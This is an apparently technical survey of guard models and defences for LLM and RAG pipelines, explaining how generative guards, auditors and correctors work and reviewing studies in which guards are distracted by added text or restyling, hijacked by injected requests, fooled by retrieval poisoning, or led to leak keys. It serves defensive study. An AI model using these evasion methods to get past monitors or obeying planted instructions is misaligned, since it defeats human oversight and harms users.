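A *generative guard* is a full language model that generates its verdict as text. Software fills a template with a policy listing what to look for, the text to check, and a request for an answer in a fixed form. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and the category of harm. Google's ShieldGemma outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the text violates a given policy. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard uses a policy that the developer writes, so the developer can change the rules without retraining the model. It generates reasoning about the policy before giving its verdict.

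Because the verdict is a token, the model assigns it a probability, and the developer can use that as a score. The model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, so the usual approach is to keep only the label tokens and rescale:

score = P("unsafe") / (P("unsafe") + P("safe"))

Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.27 and "safe" a probability of 0.63. The score is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63), or 0.30. The text passes at a threshold of 0.5, but the software blocks it at 0.25. A developer can therefore make the guard stricter without changing the model.

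Rescaling also discards information that matters for prompt injection. If the label probabilities were 0.03 and 0.07, the score would still be 0.30, but the model would have put 90% of its probability on tokens that are not verdicts. Hostile text could produce this pattern if it had begun to divert the guard to another task. A developer could treat a low total probability for the label tokens as a warning, whatever the score.

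When a guard reasons before it answers, the probability of the label depends on the reasoning it has just written. That reasoning has often already settled the answer, so the score is close to 0 or 1 and moving the threshold changes few decisions. Reasoning also takes time. *SingGuard-NSFA* notes that some generative guards are fast because they produce only a single "safe" or "unsafe" token, but they give a human reviewer no explanation.

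### Boundary tags in SingGuard-NSFA

SingGuard-NSFA is meant to catch operational threats to agents, such as prompt injection and tool misuse, rather than offensive content. Its developers trained four models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, on about 935,000 queries and 274,000 responses. They had 74 open models write this data in pairs of similarly worded examples, one risky and one harmless, so that the guard could not rely on wording alone.

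The template wraps the text to be checked in *boundary tags*, an opening and a closing marker that label it as untrusted input or untrusted output. The developers intend the tags to discourage the guard from following instructions inside the text and to show whether it is checking a query or a response. The guard then writes an analysis and lists any risks it has found.

The boundary tags may well help, but none of the experiments in *SingGuard-NSFA* compares the guard with and without them. The developers added special tokens to the model's vocabulary to mark the analysis and the list of risks, but the boundary tags are ordinary text. A hostile passage could therefore imitate them unless software removes the imitations first.

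For speed, SingGuard-NSFA can skip the written analysis and use small classifiers, or heads, which take as input the vector that the model computes at the last token. Five heads cover types of risk in queries and two cover responses. Each outputs a probability, and the guard flags the text if any of them exceeds 0.5. This takes about 50 milliseconds, compared with 3.6 to 7.2 seconds for the full analysis, and F1 fell by less than one percentage point for most of the models and test sets. The developers also trained heads on an unmodified Llama Guard 3, and its detection rate on hostile queries rose from 52.5% to 94.1%. The original model evidently contained information about these attacks that it did not use in its verdicts.

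SingGuard-NSFA checks either the query alone or the response alone, so its output guard is g(*y*), not g(*x*, *y*), and couldn't distinguish the two cases in the suitcase example. Its developers expect the output guard to catch harm that enters through retrieved pages or messages from other agents, but only once it appears in the response. They exclude the poisoning of messages between agents from its scope. The travel company could run the draft through the query guard instead, but neither check would include the customer's request.

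### Auditors of actions

An auditor checks what an agent does instead of looking for hostile wording. AlignmentCheck, another part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, receives the user's goal, a trace of the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the action the agent has just chosen. It uses an ordinary language model with a few examples in its prompt but no special training. The model describes the action, reasons about whether it serves the goal, and returns true or false. Its prompt includes an instruction to treat doubtful cases as aligned.

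In an example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, an injected tool result diverted a shopping agent into listing saved apartments. All six models tested as auditors flagged the action, but the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, did so because it mistakenly thought the agent was searching for product codes. On a test set of 300 hostile and 300 harmless scenarios, Llama 4 Maverick caught over 83% of diverted agents with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Smaller models raised many more false alarms, so this design needs a large model, which costs far more per check than an encoder.

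They also tested both guards on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks with injection attacks. With no guard, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time and agents completed 47.7% of tasks. Prompt Guard 2 reduced attack success to 7.5%, and task completion was nearly unchanged at 47.0%. AlignmentCheck reduced attack success to 2.9%, but task completion fell to 43.1%. With both guards, attack success was 1.75% and task completion was 42.7%. These results come from replaying recorded runs of ten models under a single type of attack, so they do not measure how well the guards would resist an attacker who knew about them.

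In the travel pipeline, an auditor could compare each booking change the reader makes with the customer's request. It might stop an unrequested switch of hotels even if every earlier check had missed the hidden instruction. But if the customer had asked for a new hotel, switching to the hotel owner's choice might look reasonable.

An attacker can also aim an injection at the auditor. To reduce this risk, the developers withhold raw tool output from AlignmentCheck and recommend scanning its input with Prompt Guard 2. Hostile text can still reach AlignmentCheck if the agent repeats that text in its reasoning.

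### Correctors

A corrector tries to repair text that a guard would block. In a revised version of Bergeron, the second model still critiques unsafe prompts and answers, but the first model rewrites its own answer. If the critique concerns the prompt, software appends it to the prompt as a warning. Aligner's correcting model writes the new answer itself.

Pisano and colleagues tested this with 96 attack prompts, 96 harmless prompts in the same unusual formats, and 285 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. In the table below, the same model plays both roles.

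| Model | Attack success alone | Attack success with Bergeron | Attack prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Exam questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.5% | 4.5% | 95% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.5% | 6% | 83% | 21% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.5% | 29.5% | 79% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 2-7B | 50.5% | 7% | 97% | 85% | 95% |

Llama 2 flagged nearly everything, so its high detection rate is little evidence of accuracy. But the critique only adds a caution to the prompt, so a false alarm does less harm than it would with a guard that blocks. GPT-4 still gave a clear answer to nearly all of the exam questions it had flagged.

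The design depends on the first model following the advice. Mistral-7B, which had the least safety training of the four models, sometimes flagged unsafe text but failed to correct it. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time when Mistral advised GPT-3.5, compared with 29.5% when it advised itself. An unaligned generator like the one in the travel example might ignore the advice, so a corrector that writes the new answer itself would work better.

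Correction also gives hostile instructions another route to the next model. If a corrector follows instructions in the text it checks, its critique or rewritten answer can carry the attack, whereas a blocking guard passes on only a verdict.

### Thresholds when attacks are rare

Most of the travel company's flags would be false alarms if attacks were rare, and the same is true of a more accurate guard. Suppose one detects 95% of hostile passages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These rates are close to Meta's figures for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. Suppose also that one passage in 1,000 is hostile. Out of 100,000 passages, 100 are hostile and the guard flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless passages. The share of flags that are correct is

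P(hostile | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

This problem is hard to see in benchmark results because benchmarks contain so many attacks. In the *SingGuard-NSFA* tests, 46% of the queries in the developers' own set were hostile, and 67% were hostile in a set they adapted from five public security benchmarks. The last two columns below are calculated from the published detection rates, the shares of flags that were correct, and the numbers of hostile and harmless queries.

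| Guard and test set | F1 | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags if 1 in 1,000 queries is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-NSFA 9B, own set | 97.0% | 98.6% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, own set | 64.3% | 47.7% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| SingGuard-NSFA 9B, public set | 91.3% | 97.6% | 33% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, public set | 69.2% | 63.0% | 40% | 0.2% |

On the first set, Qwen3Guard-Gen has a much lower F1 and misses more than half of the attacks, but it would raise far fewer false alarms in ordinary traffic. The very high false positive rates on the public set probably overstate how common false alarms would be in practice, because that set's harmless queries come from security benchmarks and may look much more like attacks than a typical customer's question does.

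The way a developer applies a guard can increase the rate of false alarms. If the travel company splits each web page into ten segments and discards the page when the guard flags any of them, a 1% false positive rate per segment becomes almost 10% per page, assuming the errors are independent.

A second check can reduce false alarms. SingGuard-NSFA suggests running the fast heads on all traffic and the full analysis only on what the heads flag. In the example with 100,000 passages, suppose the second check catches 90% of the hostile passages it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. About 86 hostile and 20 harmless passages would remain flagged, so roughly 81% of the final flags would be correct, but overall detection would fall from 95% to about 86%. This again assumes the two checks make independent errors. SingGuard-NSFA's two modes use the same underlying model, so a harmless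 passage that misleads one is more likely to mislead the other, and the real improvement would probably be smaller.

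## Guard models that read generated text

The travel company's output guard judges drafts from a generator that may be unaligned or influenced by a hostile web page. Published accuracy figures often come from easier conditions. When Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard in 2023, the two public benchmarks they used had labels for users' prompts but not for models' answers, so their only results for answers came from their own test set. They also expected moderating model output to differ from moderating what people post online, because models write in a different style and at different lengths, the possible harms are more varied, and the guard has to consider the question and the answer together.

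A guard's test score can also overstate its ability if its developers trained it on material similar to the test. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and only 33.8% on new ones. The new prompts may have been harder, but that probably does not explain the whole gap, since the accuracy of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B differed by only 6.5 percentage points between the two groups. Young tested prompts, not generated answers, so the figures do not apply directly to output guards, but they are a reason for developers to test a guard on drafts from the actual generator before relying on a published score.

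### Restyled answers

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four guards on answers whose presentation they had changed. The guards were WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and a classifier that the developers of HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on language models, built from Llama 2. Eiras and colleagues randomly drew 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from JailbreakBench, a dataset in which three people had labelled each answer by majority vote. Each answer therefore accounts for two percentage points of the error rate for its group.

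Another model, Mistral's Nemo, rewrote every answer as a bulleted list, as a formal news report and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning and the information. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels in 99% to 100% of cases, so a guard that changed its verdict was almost always responding to the style.

| Guard | False negative rate, original | False negative rate, bullet points | False negative rate, news | False negative rate, story | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, story |
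|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful answers in story form and 6 in their original form, although nobody had written the stories to deceive it. The figures for the original answers may be too favourable. Some of the test material came from HarmBench, and the other three guards were released after the dataset, so their developers may have trained them on it or on something similar.

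Three of the guards missed more harmful answers and raised fewer false alarms with stories, much as they would with higher thresholds. WildGuard missed five more harmful answers but wrongly flagged three fewer harmless ones, so its overall accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly in the other direction. A threshold that suits one style may therefore be wrong for another, and in the travel pipeline the generator chooses the style. A customer can also influence the style by asking for a story.

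### Answers with added text

In their other main test, Eiras and colleagues left each answer intact and added text to it. This was meant to represent either a hostile generator or an attacker whose input makes the generator write something aimed at the guard. They considered the second case unstudied, but *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that an attacker who controls only the generator's input can attack the guard that reads its output.

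Eiras and colleagues inserted the text themselves, so their results show how guards respond to such text but not how often a generator would produce it. They kept the harmful content in every answer and tried adding a plain request that the guard judge the answer safe, a long harmless passage after the answer, or harmless passages before and after it.

| False negative rate | Original answer | Request to be judged safe | Harmless text after | Harmless text before and after |
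|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 50% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 6% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 100% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate guard on the original answers. With either arrangement of harmless text, it labelled all 100 answers safe, so its accuracy on the balanced set was 50%. A developer who compared the guards only on the original answers would have chosen the one that missed every unsafe answer when the harmless text was present.

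The other guards' performance varied with the position or length of the added text. ShieldGemma improved when the harmless text came only at the end, catching 36 of the harmful answers instead of 25, but it caught only 5 with text on both sides. The HarmBench classifier seemed the most robust of the four until Eiras and colleagues tried longer passages. With at least 8,000 characters of added text, its false negative rate reached 94%.

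### Distraction and obedience

A guard *obeys* hostile text if it carries out an instruction in that text, such as a request for a particular verdict. A guard is *distracted* if it keeps to its own task but surrounding text changes its judgement. The plain request in *Know Thy Judge* tested obedience and caused at most one extra miss in 50 for any of the specialised guards. The harmless passages, which contained no instruction to the guard, had much larger effects.

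Distraction involves no instruction, so it is not strictly a form of prompt injection. A detector that looks for instructions would find none in the harmless passages. Telling the guard to ignore instructions in the draft would not help either, because the guard was not following any.

The evidence that these guards don't follow injected instructions is weaker than the evidence that they are easily distracted. Eiras and colleagues tried only one wording of the request, in which an affirmative answer meant "safe". ShieldGemma answers "yes" when the text violates its policy, so following the request literally would have made it flag more answers. No guard's false positive rate rose, including ShieldGemma's, so there is little sign that the guards followed the request, either literally or as intended. A request that matched each guard's labels might still have worked better.

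The same wording probably explains an odd result with Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge. Eiras and colleagues asked it whether each answer was harmful. After they added the request to be judged safe, its false negative rate rose from 6% to 90%, which they present as a successful attack and a reason to use specialised guards. But its false positive rate also rose, from 16% to 90%. Selene had reversed most of its verdicts, whereas a judge that followed the request would have called nearly everything safe and raised almost no false alarms. Selene may have started using "yes" to mean that an answer was safe, while the software still counted "yes" as harmful. In that case, the request changed only the meaning of its labels. Selene could still tell harmful answers from harmless ones, but the software would let the harmful ones through.

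One of several possible reasons why harmless text distracts a guard is that it can read like a polite refusal, as the passages in *Know Thy Judge* did. Real refusals contain such language and nothing harmful, so a guard may learn from its training examples that refusal language means the answer is safe. WildGuard's developers also designed it to recognise refusals, which may be why it did so badly, though none of the experiments tests this directly.

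Another possible reason is dilution. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added more and more harmless ones. The models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and a larger share of the sentences they picked out were harmless. The experiment tested language models in general, not guards, but the result fits the HarmBench classifier's failure on very long answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, dilution is hard to separate from the effect of refusal language because the longer passages also contained more of it. Adding neutral text of the same length, such as hotel descriptions, would help distinguish the two effects.

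A guard may also be influenced by how a reply is framed. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that fixed text placed before or after an unaltered reply can flip a safety judge's verdict. Some of these additions change only the tone, such as a disclaimer or a reflection on ethics. Others make a claim about the circumstances, such as that the material is for an authorised course. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) applies a related test to five guards, comparing their verdicts with and without retrieved documents.

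Claims about circumstances are harder to handle than changes of tone because they are sometimes true, as are the claims of approval in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails. An output guard that sees only the draft cannot check whether such a claim is true.

A developer might reduce distraction by splitting the draft into passages and having the guard judge each one separately, so that a long harmless ending could not affect the verdict on earlier passages. But each extra passage adds another chance of a false alarm, and the guard could miss advice that is harmful only in combination with another passage. The developer could also train the guard on distracting examples. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, found that retraining a guard cut one attack's success rate from 75% to about 1%, but an adaptive search still got past the retrained guard on 47 of 50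 items.

### Developers' warnings about injection

Inan and colleagues, who developed Llama Guard, warned that because it is a language model, it might be susceptible to prompt injection that altered or bypassed its intended use. They hired outside contractors to attack it and found no risks beyond those of Llama 2, the model they built it from. But they had not trained it to behave safely as a chat model, and they cautioned that it might produce unethical or unsafe language if used as one.

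Young observed something similar in later guards. One type of attack led Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B to write harmful content themselves instead of blocking it. They had switched from classification to a different task, so they were following instructions rather than being distracted. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was also the guard whose accuracy dropped least on new prompts, which suggests that a guard can generalise well as a classifier and still be diverted to another task.

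OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives scores for two guards and the general models OpenAI trained them from. In the hijacking test, the system message forbids the model to say a certain phrase unless a secret condition holds, and a user message is designed to make the model say it. Three other tests measure whether the model withholds a phrase, a password or the system prompt. The best possible score is 1.

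| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking by a user message | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Withholding a phrase that the developer message forbids | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Withholding a password in the system message | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| Withholding the system prompt | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

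The larger guard was better than its parent model at keeping secrets but worse at refusing to say a forbidden phrase. The smaller guard was worse than its parent on every test in the table. For a guard, the phrase tests are more worrying than the secrecy tests because its verdict is also a short, fixed piece of text. OpenAI had trained both guards to follow an instruction hierarchy, with system messages at the top and user messages at the bottom. It acknowledges that the guards tend to do worse than their parents on these tests and says more research is needed to find out why.

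These tests used the guards as chat models, which OpenAI advises against, and did not ask them to label a draft under a policy. A guard might resist hostile text better when doing the labelling it was built for, as the specialised guards in *Know Thy Judge* seemed to. But a developer who puts the policy in the system message and the draft in the user message still relies on the ranking of messages that these tests measured. A score of 0.512 gives little reason to depend on that ranking alone.

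### Verdicts checked against human judgement

Researchers also use guards to decide whether an attack on another model has worked, so a guard's errors can distort published evidence on attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four guards with human judgement: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The researchers tried five attack methods on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. Another judge, StrongREJECT, picked out the answers that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these on a scale from outright refusal to full compliance, and the researchers counted anything from partial compliance upwards as harmful. The ratings depended on whether the model had tried to comply, so an answer with instructions that would not work could still count as harmful.

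By this standard only 1,437 of the answers, or 22%, were harmful. Most of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts in this sample were therefore wrong.

The researchers compared the four guards on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The HarmBench classifier was only 45% accurate on answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to requests with no attack wording, and 58% accurate on the corresponding answers from a larger Gemma model. Performance depended on the combination of attack and model, and no attack was consistently the hardest to judge.

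An accuracy near 50% could mean that the guards flagged almost everything, which would not be surprising since StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the sample. JailJudge's scores on answers from Llama-3.1-8B suggest that a higher threshold would not fix the problem. Depending on the attack, a randomly chosen harmful answer scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Scores that rank answers this poorly cannot make a good guard at any threshold.

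These results do not show that guards perform no better than chance on ordinary traffic. Most attacks fail and produce a clear refusal, which both guards and people recognise as harmless. The researchers excluded these refusals because labelling them would have used up their budget, but including them would have raised the guards' accuracy. The selection also left out any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. The sample is therefore useful for finding false alarms, but it cannot reliably show how much harmful text a guard would let through, which is the figure the travel company most needs.

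False alarms of this kind can make an attack look more successful than it is. The Best-of-N attack, for example, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so a judge is likely to flag something harmless by mistake, and researchers usually count one flagged answer as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right. In a hypothetical case, a reported rate of 90% and a share of 30% would give a corrected rate of 27%. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

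The misses in *Know Thy Judge* have the opposite effect. A guard that overlooks harmful answers makes an attack look less successful and the attacked model look safer. Readers therefore cannot correct for unreliable judges by always adjusting published rates in the same direction.

The travel company might hope to get better verdicts by asking several guards. To measure agreement, the researchers take *p*, the share of guards that call an answer harmful, and compute

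S = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

with 0 log₂ 0 taken as 0. This is 1 when all the guards agree and 0 when they split evenly. If three of four guards call an answer harmful, *p* is 0.75 and S is about 0.19. For some kinds of request the guards agreed almost unanimously but still contradicted the human labels. They also tended to fail on the same answers. Three of the guards had overall accuracies between 51% and 59%, but where all the other guards were wrong, their accuracies were between 17% and 30%. Guards that share training data or learn similar shortcuts are likely to share mistakes, and a vote among them will not remove those.

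### Harmful code without a hostile instruction

A guard can miss harmful output even when nothing in that output is meant to influence the guard. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) studied ten open models that complete computer programs. They put a comment in each unfinished program telling the model to do something insecure, as an attacker might in a public code snippet. The prompt told the model to remove such comments after completing the code. If the model did so, the hostile instruction was gone before any guard read the result, leaving only its effect on the code.

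Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the completed programs contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary coding tasks. The insecure instruction cannot explain the whole difference, because the ordinary tasks offered fewer opportunities for a security flaw. Base models averaged 86.5% and instruction-tuned models averaged 84.5%, so a developer would have gained very little security by choosing an instruction-tuned model as the generator.

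Munir and colleagues then checked how many of the vulnerable programs three screens would catch: Bandit, which scans Python code for common security problems; taint analysis, which traces whether data from a user can reach a dangerous operation; and Phi-3, a language model used as a judge.

| Screen | Share of vulnerable programs caught | Share caught when the reference leaves out the screen under test |
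|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| Taint analysis | 32.1% | 31.4% |
| Language model judge | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| All three together | 78.4% | 74.5% |

The judge caught far more than the conventional tools, and adding those tools raised the detection rate by only 7.4 percentage points. If the three screens' errors had been independent, together they would have caught about 85%. As with the guards in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, some programs were hard for all three screens.

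These percentages depend on which programs count as vulnerable. Munir and colleagues decided this by combining the findings of five automatic detectors, without human review. Three of the detectors were the screens being tested, so they also report figures that leave the screen under test out of the reference. The programs that all three screens missed were flagged only by the other two detectors, a set of pattern rules and a search for exposed secrets. The screens did better than the table suggests if some of those findings were false alarms, and worse if all five detectors missed real weaknesses. The percentages also don't measure how much harmless code each screen would block.

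The judge in this study missed 29% of the vulnerable programs even though nobody attacked it. A generator that wrote comments to distract the judge would probably get more insecure code past it.

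## How hostile passages enter a retrieval pipeline and how the answer can be protected

An output guard reads the travel company's draft only after hostile web text could have influenced it. A developer can also intervene earlier, when the search component chooses passages and the generator answers from them.

### From web page to prompt

A RAG system first cuts each page into chunks, and where it cuts can help or hinder an attack. If the hotel owner's instruction shares a chunk with useful facts about the hotel, a search for those facts also retrieves the instruction. If the instruction is in a chunk of its own, it may not match any customer's question.

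A retriever then scores each chunk against the question. Keyword methods such as BM25 reward words that the two have in common. BM25 gives rare words more weight, gives less and less credit for repeating a word, and adjusts for the chunk's length. Embedding methods usually score a chunk *d* against a question *q* by the cosine of the angle between the vectors that an embedding model *E* produces for them:

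sim(*q*, *d*) = E(*q*) · E(*d*) / (‖E(*q*)‖ ‖E(*d*)‖)

Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the question has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and a chunk about cancellation fees has (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A hidden instruction with the vector (1, 0) scores only 0.60.

The system keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores, often five or ten, and joins them to its own instruction *i* and the question in one prompt. In the notation of Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, the answer is

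r = LLM(*i* ⊕ *q* ⊕ *p*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *p*ₖ)

where ⊕ joins texts end to end. Because all the passages share a prompt, a single hostile one can change how the model uses the others.

### Being retrieved and changing the answer

To succeed, a hostile passage must be retrieved and then influence the answer. It is retrieved only if it scores higher than the legitimate chunk in *k*-th place, which is difficult when many pages cover the same subject.

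To measure retrieval, researchers add a hostile text to a collection, run ordinary questions, and count how often the text appears in the top *k* results. To measure influence, they put the text directly into the prompt and count the answers that serve the attacker's aim. Many studies measure only influence. *PRA-RAG* (2026), for example, by default makes 20% of the eight retrieved passages hostile, rounded down, so there is always exactly one. The attack success rate from such a test overstates the risk to a customer unless the hostile text is certain to be retrieved.

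Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured retrieval separately. They added a single hostile text to each of 11 standard collections, one of which held 8.8 million documents, and counted it as retrieved if it reached the top five. Text optimised for retrieval nearly always reached the top five with all eight embedding models they tried, while unoptimised hostile text never did. The attacker in these tests could not see the collection or the embedding model's weights, and the optimisation cost as little as $0.21 per question.

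The attacker must choose the question in advance, but a hotel owner could easily guess many of the customers' questions. Chang and colleagues also tested both conditions together. In one multi-agent system, the user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and a single hostile email led GPT-4o to send out the user's login keys in about 80% of trials.

They found existing defences insufficient to keep such text out of the results. *SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, in experiments on 14 RAG components, that even the most obvious of its attacks easily got past existing retrievers and filters.

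### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

The hotel owner could plant an instruction to move the booking or publish a false statement that a rival hotel has closed. Xiang and colleagues treat both as *retrieval corruption*. Their example of a falsehood is a passage that names Mount Fuji as the highest mountain.

Unlike a planted instruction, a planted falsehood changes the model's answer without changing its task. It contains no instruction for an injection detector to find, and a model trained to ignore embedded instructions will still use it in an answer. It is also written to be relevant to the question, which makes it easier to retrieve. Falsehoods can also enter the pipeline without an attacker. Xiang and colleagues mention Google's AI Overview, which suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable content on the pages it had indexed.

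### Injections on the public web

*AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes Google's search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public web archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google used software to find typical phrases, used the Gemini model to check whether each match was out of place on its page, and had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

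The planted instructions included pranks, guidance from site owners on how to summarise their pages, and attempts to promote a business or drive AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some to delete the user's files, but few seemed sophisticated. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of detections, so the increase may be from a very low base.

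Khodayari and colleagues' published counts work out to about eight affected pages per million addresses searched. Checking the matches mattered here too, since only 43% of those in the crawl were real injections. Across all their data sources, about a tenth of the injections tried to manipulate someone's reputation, the category closest to the hotel owner's.

About 70% of these instructions were in parts of the response that a browser does not display, such as headers, comments and metadata. A pipeline that indexes only a page's displayed text would discard them before chunking, so they would never reach the generator. It might still keep text that the site had hidden by other means, such as tiny type.

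The low average rate is only limited reassurance, because a retriever does not pick pages at random. If the hotel's own page contains an instruction, most questions about that hotel may retrieve it. Both searches also relied on phrases typical of instructions to a model, so they cannot be used to estimate how common planted falsehoods are.

### Answering from each passage separately

Some defences work without recognising an attack. Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage, or each small group of passages, in a separate prompt. It then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one answer. A hostile passage can control the answer from its own prompt but cannot affect the other answers.

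The simplest version is a majority vote. Suppose a hotel charges a cancellation fee, and a customer asks whether it does. The system retrieves five passages, and every legitimate one mentions the fee.

| Hostile passages among the five | Answers of "yes" | Answers of "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | No |

One hostile passage loses the vote and three win it. It makes no difference whether they contain instructions or false statements.

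The vote also allows a *certified* bound, a guarantee that holds whatever an attacker writes. Let *k*′ be the number of passages the attacker can add. These push out the lowest-ranked legitimate passages, leaving *k* − *k*′. If the leading answer among those is ahead of the runner-up by more than *k*′ votes, the attacker cannot overturn it. In the example with one hostile passage, the four remaining legitimate votes are all "yes", so the lead of four exceeds one. The guarantee still holds with two hostile passages, where the lead is three, but not with three, where the lead is two.

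Real passages are less helpful. If only two of the five mentioned the fee and the model answered "I don't know" from the rest, two hostile passages could at least tie the vote. Xiang and colleagues argue that no method can answer reliably from the passages alone unless the useful ones outnumber the hostile ones.

Voting works when there is a fixed list of answers, but "The fee is 50 euros" and "Guests pay 50 euros" would count as different answers. RobustRAG therefore has a version that extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches

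μ = min(α · *n*, β)

where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and the developer sets α and β. The model then writes the final answer from the question and those keywords, without seeing any passages. With five answers, and invented settings of α = 0.4 and β = 3, the threshold is two. A word that appears only in the answer from one hostile passage has a count of one, so the system drops it.

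To certify this version, software counts the keywords from the remaining legitimate passages. Keywords at or above the threshold will stay whatever the attacker does, and those more than *k*′ below it cannot reach it. The attacker can influence only the keywords in between. The software generates an answer for every combination of these keywords and takes the worst answer as the guaranteed result. If there are more than 15 such keywords, it records no guarantee.

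Keywords lose too much information for long answers, so another version combines the passages while the model writes. At each step, it adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate prompts. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one hostile passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. When the two highest totals are too close, the system can use the token the model would choose without any passages.

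The evaluation focused on small numbers of hostile passages, such as one in ten. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, and ordinary RAG answered 69%. RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer for 38% of the questions, while ordinary RAG could guarantee none. Its other correct answers may well survive an attack, but the method cannot prove it. In tests with both kinds of attack, RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

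*PRA-RAG* also aims for a provable guarantee. It draws several sets of three passages from those retrieved and combines vector representations of the sets instead of counting keywords. If eight passages are retrieved, a random set of three includes any given passage 37.5% of the time, so a single hostile passage should affect only a minority of the sets.

For the travel company, the main weakness is the assumption that few retrieved passages are hostile. Xiang and colleagues consider this realistic for web search, since an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top-ranked sites. But a retriever selects chunks of pages, so one long hostile page could supply three of the top five. The company could reduce this risk by allowing each website only one vote, though an attacker with several sites could still win the vote.

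Separate prompts also make it harder to combine facts from different pages, such as a fee on one and an exemption on another. Larger groups of pages help, but they leave fewer groups to outvote a hostile one. The guarantee covers only the final answer, so the company would have to withhold the model's tools until after the vote.

### Selecting text by relevance

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) instead presents a filter, also called MINE, that keeps the text most relevant to the question and discards the rest. An instruction to write an advertisement, for example, has little to do with a question about who designed a building. The filter needs no examples of attacks and no extra calls to a language model.

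MINE splits the retrieved text into spans of a sentence or more, and turns the question and each span into vectors of length 1. It then looks for a set of spans *C* that maximises

MI(*q*, *C*) − α · Var(*C*)

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. MINE does not estimate it directly. Under a simplifying statistical assumption, it becomes

MI(*q*, *C*) = −½ log(1 − sim(*q*, *C*)²)

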